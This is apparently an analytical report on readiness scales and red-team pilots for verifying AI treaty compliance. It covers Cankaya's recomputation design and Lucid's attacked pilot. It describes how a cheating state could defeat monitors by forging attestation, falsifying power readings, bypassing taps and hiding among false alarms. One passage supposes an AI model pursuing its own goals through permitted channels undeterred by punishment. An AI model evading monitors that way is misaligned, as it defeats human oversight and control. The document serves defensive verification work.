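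Hobbs and colleagues use the two axes to show mismatches between trust and readiness, which would not be visible in a single number. People who trust a system that is not ready are overconfident, and those who distrust a ready one lose its benefits.

A treaty would need a separate trust axis for each government. The verifier's trust would correspond roughly to authentication in nuclear arms control, and the prover's to certification. For example, a hypothetical network tap might reach readiness level 7 and satisfy the prover's operators at trust level 7, while the verifier had only reached a first laboratory test at trust level 3. More engineering on the tap would not bring the treaty much closer, so the parties would do better to spend the money on giving the verifier's inspectors access to it.

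Hobbs and colleagues also describe how operators can build trust in stages, for example by letting a system decide what it would do without letting it act. The operators of AEGIS, a system for gathering scientific data, let it do more and more of the planning before they allowed it to perform an observation. Two governments could do something similar by installing monitors a year before the treaty's limits took effect. The governments would learn how often the monitors raised false alarms and whether they leaked secrets but, as in the Joint Verification Experiment, much less about resistance to cheating.

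The scale doesn't account for someone who wants the system to fail. Its tests include unusual conditions and likely errors, but not ones created on purpose. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish trust from trustworthiness, which is the system's real competence. In a treaty, the prover would benefit from any gap between the two. If it hid a flaw well enough, the verifier's trust might rise to level 8 or 9 while the device remained easy to defeat.

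Requiring universal acceptance at the top level could also let a prover that planned to cheat keep a good monitor at level 8 by claiming to be unconvinced. Spacecraft operators have no such incentive to reject a system because it works.

### Thresholds that hold back a readiness level

*A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) uses minimum standards instead of a second axis. Its AI Readiness Level, designed for AI in national security, covers five areas: alignment (the system does what its commanders intend), justified confidence, governance, data readiness and user readiness.

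Vasquez and colleagues explain that a system must meet the thresholds in these areas before it can advance up the TRL scale. Browne and colleagues applied the framework to hypothetical systems and rated some commercially mature ones, at TRL 9, as low as level 1. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) compare the thresholds to gates on the way to deployment. Their example is a model that passes a demonstration in an operational environment, which would earn it TRL 7, and then fails on data unlike its training data.

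This method would be easy to adapt. The rating is the lower of the level that the ordinary evidence supports and the highest level that the thresholds allow. Suppose the parties to a treaty decide that no monitor can rise above level 4 until a red team with a state's resources has tried and failed to defeat it. A monitor that has run without trouble in several data centres might otherwise deserve level 8, but under this rule it would get level 4. More years of trouble-free operation could not make up for the missing test.

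Vasquez and colleagues use the same arithmetic in their own scale, which has a similar name but different criteria. Six areas, such as the quality and legality of the data, can each limit a project to level 6 or level 4. In one trial, their software rated a student's project at level 7 because the model was running on a public cloud service, then lowered the rating to 4 because of a deficiency in another area.

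However, their software applies a limit only when a project's description contains explicit evidence of a problem. This is sensible for student theses, which do not discuss everything, but it would be dangerous in a treaty. A monitor that nobody had ever attacked would keep its level 8, because there would be no report of a successful attack. In a treaty, the limit should apply from the beginning and be removed only when someone produces evidence that the monitor resists attack.

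A threshold also hides the reason for a low rating. A rough laboratory assembly and a finished monitor that hasn't been red-teamed could both be at level 4, though the first needs years of engineering and the second needs a few months of testing by good attackers. The two axes of Hobbs and colleagues are better here because a reader can see both results. The threshold is safer if politicians are likely to look at only one number.

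Browne and Bailey would let commanders with an urgent need deploy a system that only partly meets one criterion, provided that they know about the shortfall and take precautions. An army that does this accepts a risk to its own operations. In a treaty, the prover might press for such an exception, and the verifier would bear the risk.

None of the five areas is specifically about security. Browne and Bailey do discuss deliberate deception, including camouflage, false data and inputs designed to confuse a model, and they recommend red teams. But they are concerned with deception by a battlefield enemy, where the system's owner wants it to report accurately. A verifier cannot assume that a data centre's owner wants the same.

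### SMART and the "state of the art"

Kumari and colleagues, who criticised TRLs for having only one dimension, propose a method closer to cybersecurity, the Software Maturity Assessment and Readiness Technique (SMART). It is meant to assess whether software is ready for the market and how good it is, including its security and privacy. They planned a handbook with a sample calculator, followed by trials to test whether the method works in practice.

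SMART is a response to a legal problem. The EU's 2016 directive on the security of network and information systems requires operators of essential services to protect their systems in proportion to the risk, with regard to the "state of the art". EU law does not define this phrase for computer security, so a company may not know whether a product is good enough to satisfy the law.

Kumari and colleagues draw on German law, where scholars distinguish three standards. The lowest, the "generally accepted rules of technology", requires that a technology be proven in practice and accepted by most experts, even if better ones are available. The "state of the art" is the next standard, and the "state of science and technology" is the highest.

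Negotiators of an AI treaty would have to make a similar choice of wording. If they named a particular tamper sensor, they would have to renegotiate when someone found a way around it. A duty to use the state of the art would avoid this, because it would change with the technology. The lowest German standard would be a poor choice for equipment that has to resist a state. Many of the seals that the Los Alamos team defeated in minutes had been in use for years, so they would probably have met that standard.

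A flexible standard also gives the parties more to argue about. In the EU, regulators and courts can decide what the phrase means in a particular case. Two rival governments might have no court that both would obey, and each would have reason to interpret the phrase in its own favour. A technical committee could reduce this problem by publishing a list of accepted equipment every year, though one side might block the committee.

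SMART was designed for operators who want to protect their own systems, as the directive requires. A treaty would also have to specify the attacker, since even the best product on the market might not withstand a state that owns a hundred copies of it.

### A scale made for AI verification

Readiness scales are easy to invent, and the review by Vasquez and colleagues covers versions for machine learning, clinical AI, public bodies, private companies and national security. *Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (2026) proposes nine levels for the written instructions that companies give to AI models, and includes security checks and minimum thresholds.

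Vasquez and colleagues list no scale for verifying AI treaties, but this is only weak evidence that none exists. They reviewed ways to grade AI systems, whereas much of the equipment for a treaty consists of sensors, seals and chips. A suitable scale could have appeared in the literature on arms control or hardware security, or in classified guidance.

Negotiators could not make a single scale just by combining the existing ones, because they grade different things. RAND's levels apply to an organisation's defences, a Common Criteria score to one attack on one product, and an assurance level to the conclusion of an audit. Suppose inspectors check a seal on a server and report that nobody has opened the server. The seal might be at TRL 9, the easiest known attack on it might score 14, and the report might reach only AAL-1 because the prover chose the server. Averaging these results would be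 meaningless, and the verifier would still have to decide whether to believe the report.

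## The 2026 progress grades and a pilot built to be attacked

Two companies that develop AI verification equipment have judged its maturity without using numbered levels. In a situation report called the Verification SITREP, the Sheffield engineering firm Amodo grades the parts of a verification system by their progress. The start-up Lucid Computing is installing a whole system on working AI servers so that outsiders can try to defeat it.

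Amodo's grades concern recomputation, in which the verifier reruns a sample of the prover's work. They are easier to understand with a specific design in mind.

### Recording everything and checking a sample

Naci Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a recomputation system for a treaty between rival states. Operators could add it to existing data centres. Cankaya wants it to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

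The design divides a data centre into groups of chips, and each group can communicate with the outside world only through a monitored link. A group used to run finished models could be as small as a few hundred chips. A tap on the link copies the traffic, computes cryptographic fingerprints of it and sends only the fingerprints to the verifier. The prover keeps the traffic and a record of what each part contained. The prover also sees everything the tap sends out and can recalculate the fingerprints to check that the tap is not leaking secrets.

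Later, the verifier picks some fingerprints at random. The prover must enter the matching data into an isolated auditing environment inside its own data centre, which contains at least three small computing clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster compares the data with the fingerprints, repeats the work and looks for violations. A verdict leaves the environment only if the clusters agree. A prover that cannot supply data matching a fingerprint fails the check outright. If the repeated work gives a different result, or if the clusters disagree, the governments must investigate.

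This design does not require a chip that both governments trust. Cankaya advises against trying to build one, partly because researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the impurities in the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Instead, both sides would inspect simple optical parts, such as the splitters that copy a signal from one glass fibre into two. Fast but untrusted AI chips could still repeat the work, and a much simpler processor would check their answers. This processor would not send the fast chips the result the prover had claimed, so they could not copy it.

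Repeated runs can produce different rounding because chips do not always add the same numbers in the same order, and a prover could exploit these differences. Cankaya's solution is to record the conditions that determine the order, including the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the chip processed together. With this information, Cankaya reproduced the results of a small language model exactly. The software is a proof of concept, and nobody has yet optimised it for speed.

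Zero-knowledge proofs, which show cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs, might eventually replace the auditing environment. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, an Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 100 such GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If every proof of a randomly chosen request succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the recorded requests broke the rules. But the proofs work with whole numbers, and making them reproduce a chip's rounding exactly is an unsolved problem.

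### The cost of stopping a hidden cheater

Cankaya's threat model is about as demanding as possible. The prover is a government that works with all the companies in its country and has some of the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world. The verifier is equally capable and wants to steal the prover's models, code and training data. Cankaya considers the use of an approved model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation to detect. A system that could catch this could also catch secret training.

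Cankaya argues that a government that must hide its cheating is far easier to defend against than one that attacks openly, because random checks need to catch only one instance. Designers can keep adding ways to detect violations until cheating is no longer worthwhile.

Cankaya thinks that even a state that had rehearsed its attacks on replicas would have to defeat all the layers at once and make the monitors produce plausible false records. If it only switched off a tap, the verifier would notice that fingerprints had stopped arriving.

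The verifier can also challenge an old fingerprint for as long as the prover has to keep the data, and examine that data with newer software. A prover therefore has to guess what future software could find. Security assessments expire as attackers' tools improve, but the verifier's tools improve too, which partly makes up for this. Later checking works only if the tap recorded the traffic correctly, and a violation discovered after several years may be too old to act on.

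The cost argument also depends heavily on guards, cameras and inspectors. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon be able to protect unguarded hardware fully against tampering by a state. The design therefore requires continuous monitoring of the people who enter the data centre, the devices they touch and the cables to the taps. Sensors would have to detect radio and sound signals that could carry data around the taps. A prover that got past these protections might bypass the taps without breaking any cryptography.

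### Objections from readers

Cankaya published the draft to attract criticism. Commenters on the forum version of *A System Overview* raised several problems, and false alarms may be the most serious.

The design uses AI systems to judge whether a piece of work served a forbidden purpose, and they will sometimes be wrong. Two commenters argued that a cheating prover could exploit these errors without evading the checks, if frequent false alarms had led the verifier to ignore alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government would gain 100 units by cheating and lose 500 if caught. If the system detects cheating 90 per cent of the time, the expected penalty is 450, which is more than the gain. But if the verifier dismisses nine in ten alarms as malfunctions, the expected penalty falls to 45 and cheating becomes worthwhile, even though the equipment still detects cheating at the same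 rate.

Cankaya's paper acknowledges this problem. It calls for tests to find the typical causes of false alarms and for an agreed procedure that establishes either an error or bad faith. But it leaves the design of that procedure out of scope, partly because that is a political question. One commenter replied that the false alarm rate is a property of the detector and limits what any procedure can establish.

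The same commenter had first objected that exact repetition would require operators to freeze or rebuild most of their software, making monitored chips so slow and expensive that serious work would move elsewhere. Cankaya answered that software for running finished models usually gives identical results under fixed conditions. The commenter accepted this for finished models but not for training, where each step depends on the ones before it. Cankaya also considers training a different problem and suggests starting with finished models. Until verification of training is ready, the parties would rely on audits of models after training. This is a serious limitation for a treaty that caps the size of training runs.

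Training across several data centres is even harder to verify, because the verifier would have to monitor extremely fast links between the sites. Cankaya suggests sampling those links at random, but expects that very large data centres will make such training unnecessary. Harack and colleagues assumed in their 2025 survey that it would be necessary, so this design would be harder to apply in their pessimistic case than Cankaya expects.

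Another commenter pointed out that the system cannot detect data centres the verifier does not know about, and that a treaty would at least need chip tracking that both sides trust. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but considered it mainly a political problem and outside the paper's scope.

Another objection was that the threat model includes only groups of people, while an AI model might pursue its own goals through permitted channels. Its traffic would match the fingerprints because the prover did run that model. The threat of punishment might not deter the model either, since it might not care what happens after it is caught.

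### Amodo's grades

Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports the SITREP's grades for the parts of a recomputation system. The table's last column gives the closest counterpart in Cankaya's design.

| Part | Grade reported by Lucid | Counterpart in Cankaya's design |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Significant progress | Repeating a piece of work and comparing the results |
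| Security of the recomputation servers | Not on track | The auditing environment and its clusters |
| Verification reporting | Not on track | The agreed verdict that leaves the environment |
| Assurance that the taps are installed correctly | Not on track | Inspection and monitoring of cables and taps |
| Physical security and audits | Not on track | Guards, sensors and random inspections |
| Red-teaming of recomputation | Not started | Attempts to run undeclared work on monitored chips |

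Unlike a TRL, a grade such as "on track" compares progress with a plan. A part at TRL 3 can be on track if nobody needs it for several years, and one at TRL 6 can be late. The grades therefore help a funder decide where to spend money next. A treaty negotiator would also need to know the plan, including when the system should work and which attacker it should withstand.

The SITREP has one clear advantage over a single readiness level. It lists red-teaming separately, so a reader can see that the algorithms have advanced but nobody has yet attacked a recomputation system.

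The pattern is plausible. In 2025, Baker and colleagues had already listed a small computing cluster that both sides could secure as an unsolved problem for network taps. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* reports on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers. A Harvard researcher presented work on a prototype that overcomes the differences between repeated runs, which fits the good grade for algorithms. The report concludes that many of the approaches discussed were not ready to deploy at scale. It also concludes that attestation from hardware in an adversary's data centre is probably insufficient on its own against states, and that external measurements are more robust against some kinds of manipulation.

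Amodo and Lucid both have a commercial interest in these assessments. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* (2026), Tom Milton, who runs Amodo, asks the British government to support the field and writes, "we're talking our own book". He also argues that verification equipment may one day be in every AI data centre and that its suppliers could become very valuable. Grades that show good algorithms and unfinished hardware suit an engineering company in this position, because it benefits if the technology looks feasible and the remaining work looks large. Lucid uses the grades to explain why its testbed is needed. The grades may still be right, and both companies publish unwelcome facts about their own field, but a treaty party would want someone else to repeat the assessment.

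Finding that person may be difficult. Milton estimates that only about 15 engineers in the world work full-time on AI verification, across fewer than a dozen projects. He also puts total spending on technical research for international coordination at less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million. Even Cankaya, who works for a non-profit, relies on Amodo's research for several parts of the design.

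### Lucid's attacked pilot

Lucid wants to move important parts of verification technology from "not started" or "not on track" to "red teamed" within 18 months. It calls the intended result an "attacked pilot", a whole system that runs on working hardware with real workloads and undergoes independent attacks whose results are public.

The first version covers two servers with eight H100s each, in a European research institute that receives government funding. It will test three kinds of claim:

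- Where the chips are. A control module starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware and gives the server an identity that inspectors can link to a physical location.
- How the operator uses them. The system compares a signed description of each job with readings of power use and network traffic.
- Which model is loaded. The trusted execution environments in the processors sign a report on the model and the software that runs it.

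A separate computer in the cluster compares this evidence and issues a signed receipt. Each receipt links to the one before, so a later change to the records should be visible. The system keeps measurements of network traffic but not its contents.

Lucid's first version differs from Cankaya's proposal because it uses attestation and a programmable network card. Cankaya's taps have fixed circuits and no software, and the design avoids relying on attestation from commercial chips. A good result for Lucid would therefore not remove "not started" from the SITREP's entry for recomputation. Lucid also plans to develop recomputation quickly and let a red team attack it in its partners' clusters. Amodo has a recomputation pilot too, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot runs on a rack of Nvidia H200s and combines network taps with DiFR,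 a method that can check repeated work even when the results differ slightly.

The best feature of Lucid's testbed is that the people who build the system are separate from those who attack it. Lucid builds and repairs the equipment, while the institute decides how to attack it and doesn't show Lucid the test plan in advance. Before the tests begin, the two sides agree on rules for publishing both failures and successes. Without such an agreement, a company could report only the attacks that failed.

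The red team's plans include attacking the firmware and debugging connections, forging attestation reports, falsifying power readings, using hidden network routes and physically tampering with the equipment. Because the institute also operates the cluster, it could give the attackers much of the access that a treaty's prover would have. For example, they could replace a firmware chip or move a power cable instead of breaking in over the internet.

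Lucid has set four acceptance targets. The system must estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent on H100 benchmarks. It must also detect when someone moves GPUs without permission and when network traffic exceeds approved limits. Finally, Lucid must fix every vulnerability the tests reveal that is rated "high" or "critical".

These targets suit a first pilot but would be too weak for a treaty. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 10 per cent error that always favoured the prover would equal the work of 10,000 chips. By Shavit's figures, about 4,000 chips could complete a very large training run in a year. The two detection targets do not specify how often the system must succeed or how hard the red team must try to defeat it. The repair target depends on severity ratings designed for ordinary computer security, where a flaw usually counts as less severe if exploiting it requires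 physical access. Under a treaty, the prover always has that access, so a flaw rated "medium" could be the most useful one to a prover that wants to cheat.

### What survival would show about a state

Lucid describes the pilot as one step in a series and says "this is not a treaty-grade verification stack". Scaling from two servers to 100,000 chips is an unsolved problem, and Lucid expects the hardest parts to be handling the number of devices and ensuring that they are installed correctly. The system also cannot detect undeclared chips, and it limits and measures side channels, such as radio emissions that carry data, but does not eliminate them.

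Negotiators would learn more from a successful attack than from a failed one. If a small team defeated the pilot with ordinary tools, a state could too, and negotiators could conclude this without knowing anything about the state's secret laboratories. If the team failed, the result would rule out some low-budget attacks and show that the parts can work together under attack. Depending on the team, it might also support a claim that the pilot can withstand criminals or industrial spies on RAND's scale, but not the most capable states.

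To make even the weaker claim, the institute would have to publish the size of the red team and the time, spare devices and AI tools available to it. Lucid promises to publish the methods and results, which could include most of this information.

Sixteen chips are also too few to measure rare false alarms. If all of them ran for the full 18 months, the pilot would collect 24 chip-years of experience. Even with no false alarms in that time, the engineers could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about 12 per cent per chip per year. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would have about 12,000 false alarms a year, more than enough for a prover to hide a violation among them. A larger pilot could measure the rate without a red team, because false alarms do not depend on an attacker.

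An assessor using the standard scale could reasonably give a successful pilot TRL 7 for domestic use, since a prototype would have worked in a real data centre with a cooperative operator. For a treaty, the same pilot would justify TRL 6 at most, for a prototype that worked in a relevant environment, and only if the red team had been a fair imitation of a state.

Milton argues that red-teaming this technology requires experience of attack and defence at nation-state level. As a first step, the article proposes that the UK AI Security Institute review existing pilots, including Amodo's, and perhaps test whether the institute can disguise training as the use of a finished model. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre would contribute expertise. Later experiments, modelled on the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment, would include industry and other governments.

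British government specialists would probably be stronger attackers than a commercial team, and they would not depend on selling the equipment. But Britain is a close US ally, so under a US-China treaty its specialists would have much the same conflict of interest as the two parties' intelligence services.
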